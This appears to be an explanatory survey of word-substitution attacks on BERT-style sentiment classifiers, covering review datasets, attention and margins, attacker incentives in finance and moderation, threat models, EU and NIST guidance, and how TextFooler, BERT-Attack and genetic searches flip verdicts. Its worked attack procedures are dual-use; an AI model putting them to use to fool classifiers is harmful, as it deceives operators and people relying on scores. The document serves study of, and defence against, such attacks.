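# Word-substitution attacks on transformer sentiment classifiers and the case for certified defences

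## How a transformer judges sentiment and why a synonym can change the verdict

Sentiment analysis is the branch of natural language processing that deals with the opinion a text expresses. Most commonly, a program classifies a review, post or survey answer as positive or negative. Companies run such classifiers over more customer feedback than their staff could read. A word-substitution attack tries to reverse the label by replacing a few words with near-synonyms, without changing the opinion a human reader finds in the text. A certified defence supplies a proof, for a given text, that no replacement from a stated list reverses the label.

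Most of these classifiers are transformers, the type of neural network that also underlies today's large language models. The effect a synonym can have depends on how the network turns words into a label and on the reviews people use to train and test it.

### The review collections

Much of the research uses the same three public collections of English reviews. Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, usually called IMDB, has 25,000 reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, all of which its makers describe as "highly polar". Because it leaves out lukewarm reviews, it is easier to classify than the mix of text a working system receives, and it probably inflates robustness figures too.

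The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) consists of single sentences from film reviews. According to *SentiWords* (2015), Socher, Perelygin and colleagues split 11,855 sentences into 215,154 phrases, and three human judges rated each phrase. Researchers can use these ratings to study how the sentiment of a sentence builds up from its parts. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (2014) distinguishes two versions of the dataset. SST-1 has five grades from very negative to very positive, while SST-2 drops the neutral sentences and keeps two labels. SST-2 is one of the nine tasks in *GLUE* (2018), a test suite for language understanding.

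The third collection comes from Yelp, a site where customers review restaurants, doctors and other businesses. *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (Zhang, Zhao and LeCun, 2015) turned its star ratings into a two-label set of 560,000 training and 38,000 test reviews. The paper describes one and two stars as negative and three and four as positive, whereas *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) and *On the rate of convergence of a classifier based on a Transformer* (2021) define four and five stars as positive. The 2015 wording looks like a slip, but the data are worth checking before building on the set, because a small change might reverse the label of a three-star review.

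The longer a text is, the more words an attacker can try to replace. SST sentences average about 20 words, while Jin and colleagues give averages of 152 words for Yelp and 215 for IMDB.

### From words to a margin

A classifier built on BERT, a transformer that Devlin, Chang and colleagues trained at Google (*BERT*, 2018), can judge whether a three-word review such as "Gripping, well-made film." is positive or negative. BERT is an encoder, so every position in the text can draw on the words to its left and right. It first learned to fill in hidden words in books and Wikipedia articles, with 15% of the tokens selected for prediction. It then learned a particular task from labelled examples, here reviews with their sentiment, in a stage called fine-tuning. BERT is old and small by the standards of 2026, but research on proofs of robustness still uses models of its type, and often much smaller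 ones.

The classifier first splits the review into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 entries. A common word such as "film" is one token, while "well-made" splits into several. Swapping one word for another can therefore change the number of tokens. BERT also places a marker token at the front, which it uses at the end of the computation.

BERT accepts at most 512 tokens. *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* (Sun, Qiu and colleagues, 2019) reports that IMDB reviews average 292 tokens and that 12.69% of them exceed the limit. Of the ways tested to shorten these reviews, keeping the first 128 and last 382 tokens gave the lowest error. Replacing a word in the discarded middle then has no effect on the verdict. *Analysis of the Evolution of Advanced Transformer-Based Language Models* (2023) reports that lowering the limit from 384 tokens to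 64 reduced F1, a measure of classification quality, by 8.3 points on IMDB.

Next, the classifier turns each token into an embedding, which in the standard BERT is a vector of 768 numbers. BERT adds a second vector for the token's position in the text and a third for the segment it belongs to, which matters only when the input is a pair of texts. After this step the model no longer uses the letters. The vectors for "film" and "movie" may be close together, but they are not identical, so even a perfect synonym gives the network a different input.

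The vectors then pass through 12 layers, and in each of them the central operation is attention. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, defined it as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Each layer multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value, which form the rows of Q, K and V. To update the position of "film", the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key of every position in the text, including its own. A large dot product means a good match. The layer divides the dot products by √d, where d is the length of a key, to keep them moderate, and the softmax function turns the results into positive weights that sum to 1. The output at "film" is the weighted average of all the values. For example, with hypothetical weights of 0.6 for "gripping", 0.3 for "well-made" and 0.1 for "film" itself,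 ignoring punctuation, most of the new vector at "film" would come from "gripping".

The standard BERT does this 12 times in parallel in each layer, with different matrices, and then passes every position through a small feed-forward network. Repeating the procedure over successive layers reduces errors. Sun and colleagues had an error rate of 11.07% when they classified IMDB reviews from the output of the first layer, and 5.42% when they used the last.

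The classifier takes the marker token's final vector, which draws on the entire review, and multiplies it by one more learned matrix to get one score per class. A last softmax converts the scores into probabilities without changing their order, so the classifier picks the class with the higher score.

The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the score of the highest-scoring other class. With two labels and a margin m, the probability of the predicted class is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), so a margin of 1.7 corresponds to about 85% and a margin of 0 to an even split. An alteration flips the verdict when it pushes the margin of the originally predicted class below zero. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) also uses this margin to define robustness, requiring it to stay above zero for every permitted alteration of the input.

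Accuracy, the usual measure of a classifier, depends only on the sign of the margin. The two sizes of BERT that Devlin and colleagues tested classified 93.5% and 94.9% of the SST-2 test sentences correctly. Those percentages would be the same whether the margins of the correct verdicts were wide or barely positive.

### Adversarial examples in text

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model misclassifies it, although a human would still give it the original label. The model under attack is called the target model. Jin and colleagues want an altered text to change the target model's verdict, keep the same label and meaning in people's judgment, and read as natural, grammatical language. Their formal definition requires only that the verdict change and that a similarity score between the two texts stay above a threshold. Whether that score adequately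 reflects human judgment is an empirical question.

The idea of adversarial attacks came to text from image recognition, but it transfers awkwardly because words are discrete. An image is a grid of numbers, so an attacker can shift every pixel by an amount too small for the eye to notice. With text, a small step from the embedding of "film" may not land on another word, even if a step in that direction would help change the verdict. The attacker has to replace one whole word with another and accept whatever change in the vector results.

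Text attacks also differ from image attacks in that readers can see the change. Nobody notices a slightly brighter pixel, but anyone can see that "movie" has replaced "film" in a review. A text attack therefore has to preserve the opinion a reader takes from the review, and readers may disagree about whether it does.

Alterations can be made to characters, words or sentences. Character changes are typos and misspellings, such as "griping" for "gripping". Word changes replace or delete single words. Sentence changes paraphrase the text or add distracting material. Jin and colleagues object that misspellings, deletions and inserted phrases produce unnatural sentences. Paraphrases can read naturally, but nobody can list every paraphrase of a review, so it is hard to prove anything about them.

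In this field, word substitution means replacing words one for one, leaving their order and number unchanged. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) defines the possible results exactly. For position i of a text x, the substitution set S(x,i) contains the words allowed there, including the original. The perturbation space is the set of all texts made by choosing one word from the substitution set at every position. Its size is the product of the sizes of those sets, so it grows very fast as texts get longer. For IMDB reviews, Jia and colleagues report a median of 10³¹ texts and a maximum of 10²⁷¹. Running a classifier over the median space at a billion texts a second would take about 300 trillion years.

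### Why sentiment is the usual test

Sentiment classification suits this research because its labels are few and clear. With two classes, it is clear what counts as a flip, and replacing a word with a synonym should not change the opinion expressed. Substitutions are more likely to change the right answer in other tasks, such as textual entailment, where a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. Replacing "guitar" with "instrument" can change whether it does.

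The assumption that synonyms preserve the label is older than the attacks. Zhang and colleagues used it in 2015 to enlarge their training data by replacing randomly chosen words with entries from a thesaurus and keeping each text's original label, since paying people to rephrase that many reviews was impractical. Sentiment is still the standard test, and all 1,400 verification tasks in Liu and colleagues' 2026 paper were on sentiment analysis models.

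The assumption that synonyms preserve meaning is good but not perfect. Jia and colleagues give an example of a successful attack on a review that praises someone who "made one of the best films". Three replacements turn the phrase into "delivered one of the better movies", and the classifier's verdict changes from positive to negative. Most readers would still call the new version positive. But "one of the better" is fainter praise than "one of the best", so a classifier would be right to lower its score a little, though not below zero.

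### How three small shifts add up

The arithmetic of such a flip is easiest to see in a classifier much simpler than BERT. Suppose each word adds a fixed number to a total, and the review is positive if the total is above zero. To use invented figures, "gripping" adds 1.2, "well-made" adds 0.6 and "film" adds −0.1, so the review scores 1.7. Each word has one permitted replacement: "engrossing" adds 0.3, "well-crafted" adds 0.1 and "movie" adds −0.5. With two choices at each of three positions, the perturbation space contains eight texts.

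| Text | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gripping, well-made film | 1.7 | positive |
| Engrossing, well-made film | 0.8 | positive |
| Gripping, well-crafted film | 1.2 | positive |
| Gripping, well-made movie | 1.3 | positive |
| Engrossing, well-crafted film | 0.3 | positive |
| Engrossing, well-made movie | 0.4 | positive |
| Gripping, well-crafted movie | 0.8 | positive |
| Engrossing, well-crafted movie | −0.1 | negative |

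The total is the margin of the positive class. No single swap brings it below zero, and neither does any pair. All three together do, because their shifts of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 sum to 1.8 against a margin of 1.7. A tester who tried every replacement one at a time, or even two at a time, would have passed this classifier as safe. A long review gives an attacker more room. Forty replacements that each cost 0.05 would use up a margin of 2, although no one of them would look like a weakness. (Long reviews may also start with larger margins, which works the other way.)

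Zhang and colleagues fitted a classifier of this additive kind to the Yelp polarity set. It learned a weight for each of the 50,000 most frequent words, ignored word order, and misclassified only 7.76% of the test reviews. BERT, after extra pre-training on Yelp texts, reduced the error to 1.92% in experiments by Sun and colleagues. Judging sentiment is evidently in large part a matter of adding up words. The IMDB release even includes a file with the expected rating of each word, according to the copy of its documentation on Hugging Face. Such weights depend on the reviews in which each word happened to occur. If people who write "movie" are on average a little less pleased than people who write "film", a classifier learns the difference, though the two words mean the same. Replacing a word with one that was rare in the training data adds further uncertainty.

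Giving all synonyms the same embedding would stop swaps from changing the verdict, but no sentiment classifier could work that way. A word's synonyms have synonyms of their own, and the meaning drifts with each step. Jia and colleagues found that merging all the words connected in this way would have put 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary into a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

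With the additive classifier, we can easily find the worst text in the perturbation space by choosing the word with the lowest score at each position and adding up those scores. For a review with 40 replaceable words and nine choices for each, this means checking 360 numbers instead of about 10³⁸ texts.

This shortcut does not work for a transformer, because attention lets words change each other's effect. Suppose that "well-crafted" still adds 0.1 beside "gripping" but adds −0.3 beside "engrossing". Tested alone, the two replacements give the same totals as before, 0.8 and 1.2. Together, with "film" left in place, they give −0.1 instead of the 0.3 expected from adding their separate effects, so two swaps are enough to flip the verdict. Interactions can also protect a verdict, when one replacement cancels the harm of another. The separate effects of replacements therefore do not determine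 their combined effect, and the worst combination may include replacements that looked harmless, or even favourable, when tested alone.

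## Who would attack a sentiment classifier, and what they would gain

Finding a combination of word replacements that changes a classifier's output takes effort, and people will make that effort only if they benefit from the error. With many sentiment classifiers, they don't. For example, a hotel chain might use one on guest surveys to find out whether people like the new breakfast. The guests write the text, and they gain nothing if it is misclassified. If the chain starts to base managers' bonuses on the score, and managers can enter comments themselves, the managers become possible attackers.

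A classifier is security-sensitive when someone who controls part of its input benefits from a wrong verdict and the verdict leads to an action before anyone checks it. To judge this, its operator should write down what the verdict triggers (a trade, a ranking, a deletion, a point on a chart), who gains if it is wrong, and how much of the text that person can write. The operator should also consider whether that person could get the same result by lying, since a defence against synonym substitution won't prevent this easier attack.

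### Observed behaviour: companies that write for machines

The best evidence that people adapt their wording to sentiment software comes from the reports that listed companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2022) cite an SEC estimate that bots account for as much as 85% of document visits. They counted an internet address as a machine if it downloaded the filings of more than 50 companies in a day, and they added known web crawlers. Two hedge funds, Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma, topped the list with over 500,000 downloads each. When machine downloads were one standard deviation higher, the first trade after a filing came 7 to 12 seconds sooner.

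The study uses a change in how such programs score tone. Analysts had long counted negative words with a general-purpose list, the Harvard Psychosociological Dictionary. In 2011 Loughran and McDonald published a list made for financial text, which trading algorithms came to use. Companies could then look up which words would count against them. Cao and colleagues compared filings with many and with few machine downloads, before and after 2011. They measured the frequency of negative words on the new list minus the frequency of those on the Harvard list. Subtracting the Harvard frequency helps rule out the explanation that some companies just had better news, since good news should make negative words on both lists rarer.

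After 2011 this difference fell more for companies with more machine readers. A regression on 158,515 filings, comparing each company with itself over time, gave a coefficient of −0.079 and a t-statistic of −8.94 (values beyond about ±2 are conventionally considered unlikely to be chance). Words on the new list account for −0.050 of the coefficient, while Harvard words moved slightly the other way, by 0.029. Before 2011 the two groups of companies followed parallel trends. The words whose use dropped most include "correction" (37.6%), "restatement" (32.5%) and "declined" (20.6%). Some of that decline probably reflects the recovery from the financial crisis, so the comparison between the lists is better evidence than the raw counts.

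Counting words from a list is the simplest form of the additive classifier described in the previous section. Cao and colleagues also looked for a response to BERT, using the share of sentences it classed as negative in filings from 2016 to 2019. They estimated machine readership by the share of a company's stock held by investment firms that had advertised AI jobs in the previous five years. After BERT's release, companies with more such owners filed a smaller share of negative sentences (coefficient −4.276, t-statistic −2.13). A second measure, based on how many people with IT degrees live where the investors have their headquarters, gave a clearer result (−0.983, t-statistic −3.61). Both regressions use fewer than 7,000 observations, so the evidence that companies adapt to a transformer is weaker than the evidence that they adapt to a word list.

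None of this proves that companies produce adversarial examples. A company drafting its annual report has no finished original with a known correct label. It can replace "restatement" with "revision", which keeps the facts, or omit the awkward sentence, which doesn't, and word frequencies alone don't show which it did. The regressions also measure only what companies wrote, not whether it caused any trader's model to misclassify the text. Still, they suggest that the motive is real. In the journal version, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) report that the effect was stronger in companies with more to gain, such as those that needed outside financing, and in those with less to fear from lawsuits. This is what one would expect if managers weigh the benefit of a better score against the legal risk of a flattering text.

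### Laboratory attack: one word in one tweet

A company controls its own filings, so an outsider who wants to mislead a trading program has to get text into its input some other way. *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tests one such way. Its three target models use tweets about a company and numerical market data to predict whether the company's share price will rise or fall. This task is related to sentiment classification, but the label is the later price movement, not the writer's opinion. None of the three models is a transformer.

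The attacker in this experiment cannot edit other people's tweets, so they pick a genuine tweet about the company, replace one word and post the altered copy as a quote tweet, Twitter's format for reposting a message with an addition. The prediction model then receives both the copy and the original. Choosing the tweet, the word and the replacement is a search over yes-or-no decisions. Xie and colleagues let each decision take values between yes and no so that they could follow the model's gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would change the output. Computing these gradients requires access to the model's weights.

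The test data contained 10,824 instances covering 88 stocks from 2014 to 2016. With one tweet and one changed word, one search method reversed between 16.4% and 16.8% of the predictions it attacked, depending on the model, and another reversed between 11.8% and 19.7%. A random version of the attack reversed 4.5% to 11.9%. These rates matter because the best models for predicting daily price movements are right only about 60% of the time. If a model with 60% accuracy lost one in six of its correct answers, its accuracy would fall to 50%, the same as random guessing.

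Xie and colleagues then simulated investing $10,000 in a strategy guided by one of the models, Stocknet. After about two years, the portfolio was worth 75% of its starting value without the attack and 43% with it, so the attack added $3,200 to the $2,500 that the strategy lost unaided.

This sum is a poor guide to what a real attacker could earn. Xie and colleagues attacked only instances the model had predicted correctly, which a real attacker could not identify without knowing the next day's price. Flipping predictions blindly would correct some wrong ones. If the trading simulation also attacked only correct predictions, it relied on information a real attacker would not have. The attacker also would not automatically gain what the investor lost. To profit, the attacker would have to hold a position that benefits from the victim's trades, and the victim would have to trade enough to move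 the price.

The example that Xie and colleagues give also raises doubt about whether the substituted words are synonyms. In a tweet about the mining company BHP, details of a demerger were "expected to be filled in on Tuesday", and the attack changed "filled" to "exercised". But "exercised in on Tuesday" is not English and does not mean the same. Xie and colleagues argue that such tweets would probably get past human checks and Twitter's moderation, and perhaps they would, given how carelessly people read and write tweets.

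### Conjecture: reviews, reputation and moderation

Outside finance, the argument that someone would attack a sentiment classifier rests mostly on incentives. If a shopping site ranked products by the sentiment of their reviews, every seller would want a positive score. But a seller who fakes reviews has no use for synonyms that confuse a classifier. He can write that the product is wonderful, which would both get a positive score and deceive customers.

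Word substitution is useful to an attacker who wants a classifier to score a text differently from how a human would read it. A competitor might want to post a damning review that customers understand but the site's software classifies as positive, so that it never reaches complaints staff. A public relations agency whose client measures success by the sentiment of press coverage has a motive to choose words that score well, much as listed companies seem to do. Both scenarios are plausible but conjectural.

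Someone who sends abuse wants the target to understand it and the moderation filter to miss it. Researchers had already demonstrated adversarial examples against simple spam filters in 2004, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Moderation filters, however, are usually built to detect abuse or banned content, and negative sentiment is a poor proxy for either. An angry complaint about a broken kettle is negative but acceptable. An operator who uses a sentiment score to hide or delete posts should treat the classifier as security-sensitive, but results for film reviews may not carry over to it.

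### Documented attacks

The NIST report also describes real-world evasion attacks, which alter the input to a trained model to get a wrong output. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification with masks, deepfakes and other people's pictures, many of them aimed at unemployment benefits. Criminals altered web pages to get past a commercial phishing detector. Researchers with no criminal intent evaded malware detectors and an email protection system.

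Sentiment analysis does not appear among these cases, and neither Cao and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues document a malicious word-substitution attack on a sentiment classifier in use. The NIST report dates from March 2025, so it does not cover later attacks, but there is no documented case from 2025 or 2026 either. This absence is limited reassurance, because a successful attack leaves only an ordinary-looking text and a slightly odd score. The victim may never notice, and a trading firm that did notice would have little reason to publish it.

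### Whether an attacker needs to be subtle

Researchers who study word substitution assume an attacker who tries to preserve a text's meaning and grammar. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) defends this assumption by arguing that a practical attack has to go unnoticed, and that people and grammar checkers easily spot invalid words and broken syntax.

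In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue that most papers mix up several reasons for altering texts, among them security, evaluating a model and producing more training data, and so lose sight of what an attacker would want. They say security research should use tasks where security is at stake and start from the goals of real attackers. They released Advbench, a collection of datasets for such tasks, and proposed an attack built from simple heuristic rules that, they report, easily achieves those goals.

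The available evidence on real attackers supports Chen and colleagues. In the phishing case, the detector had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, in which attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images. None had used the optimisation methods common in the research literature. The samples were images of web pages rather than texts, but it is hard to see why people who send abuse or spam would use more sophisticated methods, since they don't need to search for synonyms if "st*pid" gets past the filter.

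The two positions are easier to reconcile if we distinguish text that a reader can understand from text that looks unaltered. The sender of an insult has to preserve its meaning but has no reason to hide the change, since the target may well notice the asterisk and will still understand the insult. A company filing also has to look unaltered, because auditors, investors and lawyers read it and a misspelled "restatement" would embarrass the company. When no human reads the text, the attacker doesn't need to preserve even the meaning and can submit any string that gets the desired score.

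Another reason to doubt that an attacker would carefully substitute words is that posting a falsehood is easier. Xie and colleagues themselves cite the events of 23 April 2013, when a hacker used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report two explosions in the White House and an injury to Barack Obama. The message caused the stock market to lose $136 billion in value within a minute. Swapping near-synonyms in a true tweet probably could not have had a comparable effect.

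But the hacker first had to break into the account of a trusted news agency. The same sentence from an unknown user would probably have had no effect. A false report is also easy to refute, and it can expose its author to prosecution. Meaning-preserving edits are therefore most attractive to people who have to stand by what they write. A company is not allowed to deny that it restated its accounts, but it has some freedom in how to phrase the admission. These edits also suit an attacker who relies on someone else's credibility, as in the quote-tweet attack, where the altered copy stays close enough to a genuine message to pass the model's relevance filter. They also suit anyone who wants to get a message past a program but still have people understand it, if cruder tricks fail. For example, if a platform corrects misspellings before it classifies a post, abusers would have more reason to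 substitute real words.

An attacker who posts anonymous reviews or spreads rumours usually does better by lying than by swapping synonyms. An operator who faces mainly such attackers should spend money on checking who wrote a text and whether it is true before paying for defences against word substitution.

A classifier that nobody wants to attack can still be worth testing, because two customers who make the same complaint in different words should get the same score. Reliability of this kind is one of the purposes of testing that Chen and colleagues want to separate from security. The average effect of ordinary rewording measures it better than the worst case a determined opponent could find.

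### Writing down the threat model

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Without one, a claim that a classifier is robust has no definite meaning. The table sets out five choices and fills them in for the two finance cases. The entries for the filing illustrate what a company could do, since Cao and colleagues did not observe how anyone drafted a text.

| Choice | Company drafting a filing | Attacker posting a quote tweet |
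|---|---|---|
| Goal | a less negative score for its own text | a reversed price prediction |
| Knowledge | everything about a published word list; little about an investor's private model | the model's weights |
| Query budget | unlimited on its own copy; none on the investor's model | unlimited, as the attacker holds the model |
| Permitted edits | any wording that the company can defend as true | one replaced word in an added copy of a genuine tweet |
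| Human readers | investors, auditors, lawyers | other Twitter users, but perhaps nobody before the trade |

A description of the attacker's goal should specify the direction of the error. A seller gains when negative reviews are classified as positive and has no interest in the reverse, so a figure averaged over both directions may hide how often the classifier makes the error the seller wants.

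Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and look at the results. Gray-box attacks lie in between. If the system returns its scores, an attacker can see that replacing "gripping" lowered the margin from 1.7 to 0.8 and keep that replacement while trying the next. If it returns only the label, both versions come back as "positive", and the attacker learns nothing until the label changes.

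The query budget is the number of altered texts an attacker can submit. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, although that figure covers attacks on machine learning in general and was not measured on sentiment classifiers specifically. At one query a second, 1,000 queries take about 17 minutes. Limiting queries per account helps if accounts are hard to obtain.

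Hiding the scores and limiting the queries cannot stop an attacker who practises on a different model. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains or downloads a substitute, finds adversarial examples for it at leisure and tries them on the real target, hoping that both models make the same mistakes. The researchers who got past the email protection system did this with a model they had trained to imitate it. Anyone can download BERT, so a company can use it to make an educated guess about how an investor's fine-tuned version will judge a draft. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical, but recommend studying white-box attacks too, to learn how a system fares against a worst-case attacker.

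A certificate makes some of these choices unnecessary because it covers every text in the perturbation space. It holds whether the attacker has the weights or only the label, and however many queries he makes. Its protection then depends on which edits the perturbation space permits. A certificate for synonym replacement offers no protection against "st*pid" if the substitution sets contain only dictionary words. The quote-tweet attack changes only one word, but the certificate would not cover it either, because the attack adds the altered tweet to the input and leaves the original in place.

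The last choice, whether a human reads the text, determines how strict the substitution sets should be. If an editor reads every text before any action is taken, the sets can leave out replacements that sound wrong, because the editor would catch them. For a fully automatic system, the sets should include those replacements.

### What official guidance asks

The NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues is the main official US guidance on attacks of this kind. It defines terms and describes attacks and countermeasures, but it is voluntary and explicitly creates no legal standard. On evasion, it mainly calls for developers to test a defence against strong adaptive attacks, which are designed by someone who knows the defence. The poor track record of published defences is the reason for this advice, and Vassilev and colleagues cite one group of researchers who broke 13 of them with adaptive attacks.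 They consider the most promising approaches to be training on adversarial examples, randomized smoothing (which takes a vote over randomly altered copies of an input) and formal verification, but they warn that all three reduce accuracy or require more computing time.

Vassilev and colleagues recommend no threshold for how much risk an organisation should accept, because that depends on the use. They also say little about text in particular, beyond noting that words are discrete and that an adversarial example has to preserve the meaning of the original. An operator can use the report's vocabulary and testing principle, but has to work out alone whether a given sentiment classifier needs either.

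The European Union's AI Act is binding but applies to few sentiment classifiers. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, it explicitly requires measures against evasion, meaning inputs designed to make a model err. It doesn't specify a method or a minimum score, so it doesn't require a robustness certificate.

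Whether Article 15 applies depends on what the system is used for. The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one, or if it serves a purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring of individuals or access to education. Trading on news, ranking products by their reviews and ordinary content moderation are not on that list. Annex III does include emotion recognition, but the Act defines this as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so a program that judges only the wording of a review falls outside the definition.

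A sentiment classifier can still come under Article 15 as part of a larger system. Annex III covers AI used to monitor and evaluate workers' performance. If a delivery company scores customers' comments about each driver and uses the scores to decide who keeps getting shifts, the system very probably counts as high-risk. It also meets the test for security-sensitivity, because a rival driver who can pose as a customer has a reason to want a wrong score and can write the text being scored.

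## Running a word-substitution attack and measuring the damage

An operator who worries that a rival driver could manipulate the scoring of customers' comments can run the attack first to find out how hard that would be. The tester takes a sample of texts that the classifier labels correctly, tries to change each label by making permitted word substitutions, and counts how many labels change.

Most attacks follow the same steps for each text. They rank the words by their effect on the score, propose replacements for the top-ranked word, and filter out unsuitable ones. They keep the replacement that lowers the margin most and move on to the next word, stopping when the verdict flips or the words run out. The software library *TextAttack* (2020) builds every attack from four parts: a goal, a transformation that proposes replacements, a list of constraints and a search method. A tester can therefore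 change one part and keep the rest, which is important when comparing results.

Four older attacks still serve as reference points. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues used a genetic algorithm in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018). PWWS ("probability weighted word saliency") and Jin and colleagues' TextFooler both appeared in 2019. In *BERT-ATTACK* (2020), Li, Ma and colleagues used one copy of BERT to propose replacements that would fool another. A recent attack by Enhos, Wein and Alfeld, described in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact* (2025), is designed to submit as few texts to the target model as possible.

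### Ranking the words

TextFooler deletes each word in turn and records how far the score of the correct class falls. If F(X) is that score for text X, the importance of word i is

I(i) = F(X) − F(X without word i)

If deleting a word changes the predicted class, TextFooler adds the rise in the new class's score to the word's importance score, which moves the word up the ranking. BERT-Attack replaces each word with BERT's mask token instead of deleting it, and then tries substitutions for only a fixed percentage of the words, starting with the most important. Both methods need one query per word to rank the words.

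These scores measure how much a word contributes, but an important word may have no harmful synonym. PWWS therefore combines a word's importance with the change in probability that its best synonym causes. The genetic attack picks words at random instead of ranking them, favouring those with many close neighbours among the word embeddings and skipping common articles and prepositions.

Ranking the words makes a greedy attack much more damaging. On MR, a collection of film-review sentences averaging 20 words, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

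### Proposing and filtering replacements

The genetic attack and TextFooler both look for synonyms among word embeddings adjusted to place synonyms close together. The genetic attack takes the eight nearest neighbours within a fixed distance and keeps the four most likely in context according to a language model. TextFooler takes up to 50 neighbours with a cosine similarity (how closely two vectors point in the same direction) of at least 0.7. It discards words of a different part of speech, then any replacement that makes the whole text too different from the original, as measured by a separate model, the Universal Sentence Encoder.

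*Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2021) says that PWWS uses WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning, and replaces names only with similar names.

BERT-Attack runs BERT once over the original text and takes the most probable words at each position as substitutes, so it needs no list of synonyms. Li and colleagues leave the original word visible because BERT would otherwise propose any word that fits the gap, including words with an unrelated meaning. Even so, BERT doesn't reliably separate synonyms from antonyms, since words like "good" and "bad" fit the same contexts. For sentiment tasks, the attack therefore uses a dictionary to remove antonyms. When BERT splits a word into t tokens, K predictions for each token give Kᵗ combinations, which the attack ranks by using BERT to score their plausibility.

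The filters determine which texts count as legitimate, so they affect the result as much as the search does. The next section discusses whether texts that pass the filters keep their meaning.

### A greedy search on the three-word review

With the additive classifier from the first section, "Gripping, well-made film" has a margin of 1.7, and each word has one permitted replacement. A search in the manner of TextFooler submits these texts:

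| Query | Text submitted | Purpose | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gripping, well-made film | starting score | 1.7 |
| 2 | Well-made film | rank "gripping" | 0.5 |
| 3 | Gripping film | rank "well-made" | 1.1 |
| 4 | Gripping, well-made | rank "film" | 1.8 |
| 5 | Engrossing, well-made film | replace "gripping" | 0.8 |
| 6 | Engrossing, well-crafted film | replace "well-made" | 0.3 |
| 7 | Engrossing, well-crafted movie | replace "film" | −0.1 |

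The classifier's prediction flips at the seventh query. Trying all eight texts in the perturbation space would have taken about as many, but the greedy search saves more queries on longer texts. For a text of n words with k replacements each, it needs at most 1 + n + nk queries. For the 40-word review in the first section, with eight replacements for each word, that is 361 queries, while the perturbation space is far too large to search exhaustively.

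The example also exposes a weakness of the ranking. Deleting "film" raises the margin, so "film" ranks last, yet the attack can't succeed without replacing it. An attack restricted to the two highest-ranked words would have stopped at 0.3 and recorded the review as robust.

BERT-Attack stops at the first replacement that changes the classifier's prediction, whereas TextFooler checks all the candidates for the current word and, if several change the prediction, chooses the one that keeps the text most similar to the original.

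### Searching with a population

A greedy search never reverses a choice, while the genetic attack keeps 60 altered versions of the text at once and is more likely to pair those closest to flipping the verdict as parents. Each word of a child comes at random from one parent or the other, and the attack then makes one further replacement. For example, "Engrossing, well-made film" and "Gripping, well-crafted movie" both have a margin of 0.8. One in eight of their children would be "Engrossing, well-crafted movie", which flips the verdict. The best version in each generation carries over unchanged, and the search stops after 20 generations or when it has altered more than 20% of the words.

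Alzantot and colleagues tested this on 1,000 correctly classified IMDB reviews of at most 100 words. The target was an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text word by word. The genetic search flipped 97% of the verdicts, changing 14.7% of the words on average. A greedy version with the same word-replacement procedure flipped 52% and changed 19% of the words. It chose which words to replace at random, so it was weaker than TextFooler.

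A population-based search takes about 300 queries per generation, or 6,000 for a full run, because it scores 60 versions of the text and up to four candidates for each. Researchers are still developing the approach. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) combines a genetic search with word embeddings and random word choice, and reports larger drops in accuracy than other leading attacks.

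### Doing the search in advance

Enhos and colleagues reduced the number of queries by moving most of the search to a preparation phase. They took the 200 most frequent words in IMDB reviews, apart from stop words and names, and attacked reviews containing them with a modified TextFooler. They recorded every replacement that contributed to a flip and gave it a score with four main parts:

- the drop it causes in the model's confidence
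- its weight in a simple linear model fitted to the classifier's outputs (a technique called LIME)
- the share of attempts in which it flipped a label
- a deduction for changing the meaning

As printed, the last part of the formula would reward a change of meaning. This contradicts the accompanying explanation and is presumably a slip, so anyone who reimplements the attack should check it.

To attack a new review, the program applies the highest-scoring replacements from its dictionary until the verdict flips, up to a limit of 30. It then restores the original words one at a time and keeps only the replacements needed for the flip. The program uses separate dictionaries for positive and negative reviews, and reversing the entries of one gives an overlap of only about 5% with the other. For example, replacing "brilliant" with "brainy" helps to turn a positive verdict negative, but the reverse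 swap doesn't necessarily help to turn a negative verdict positive.

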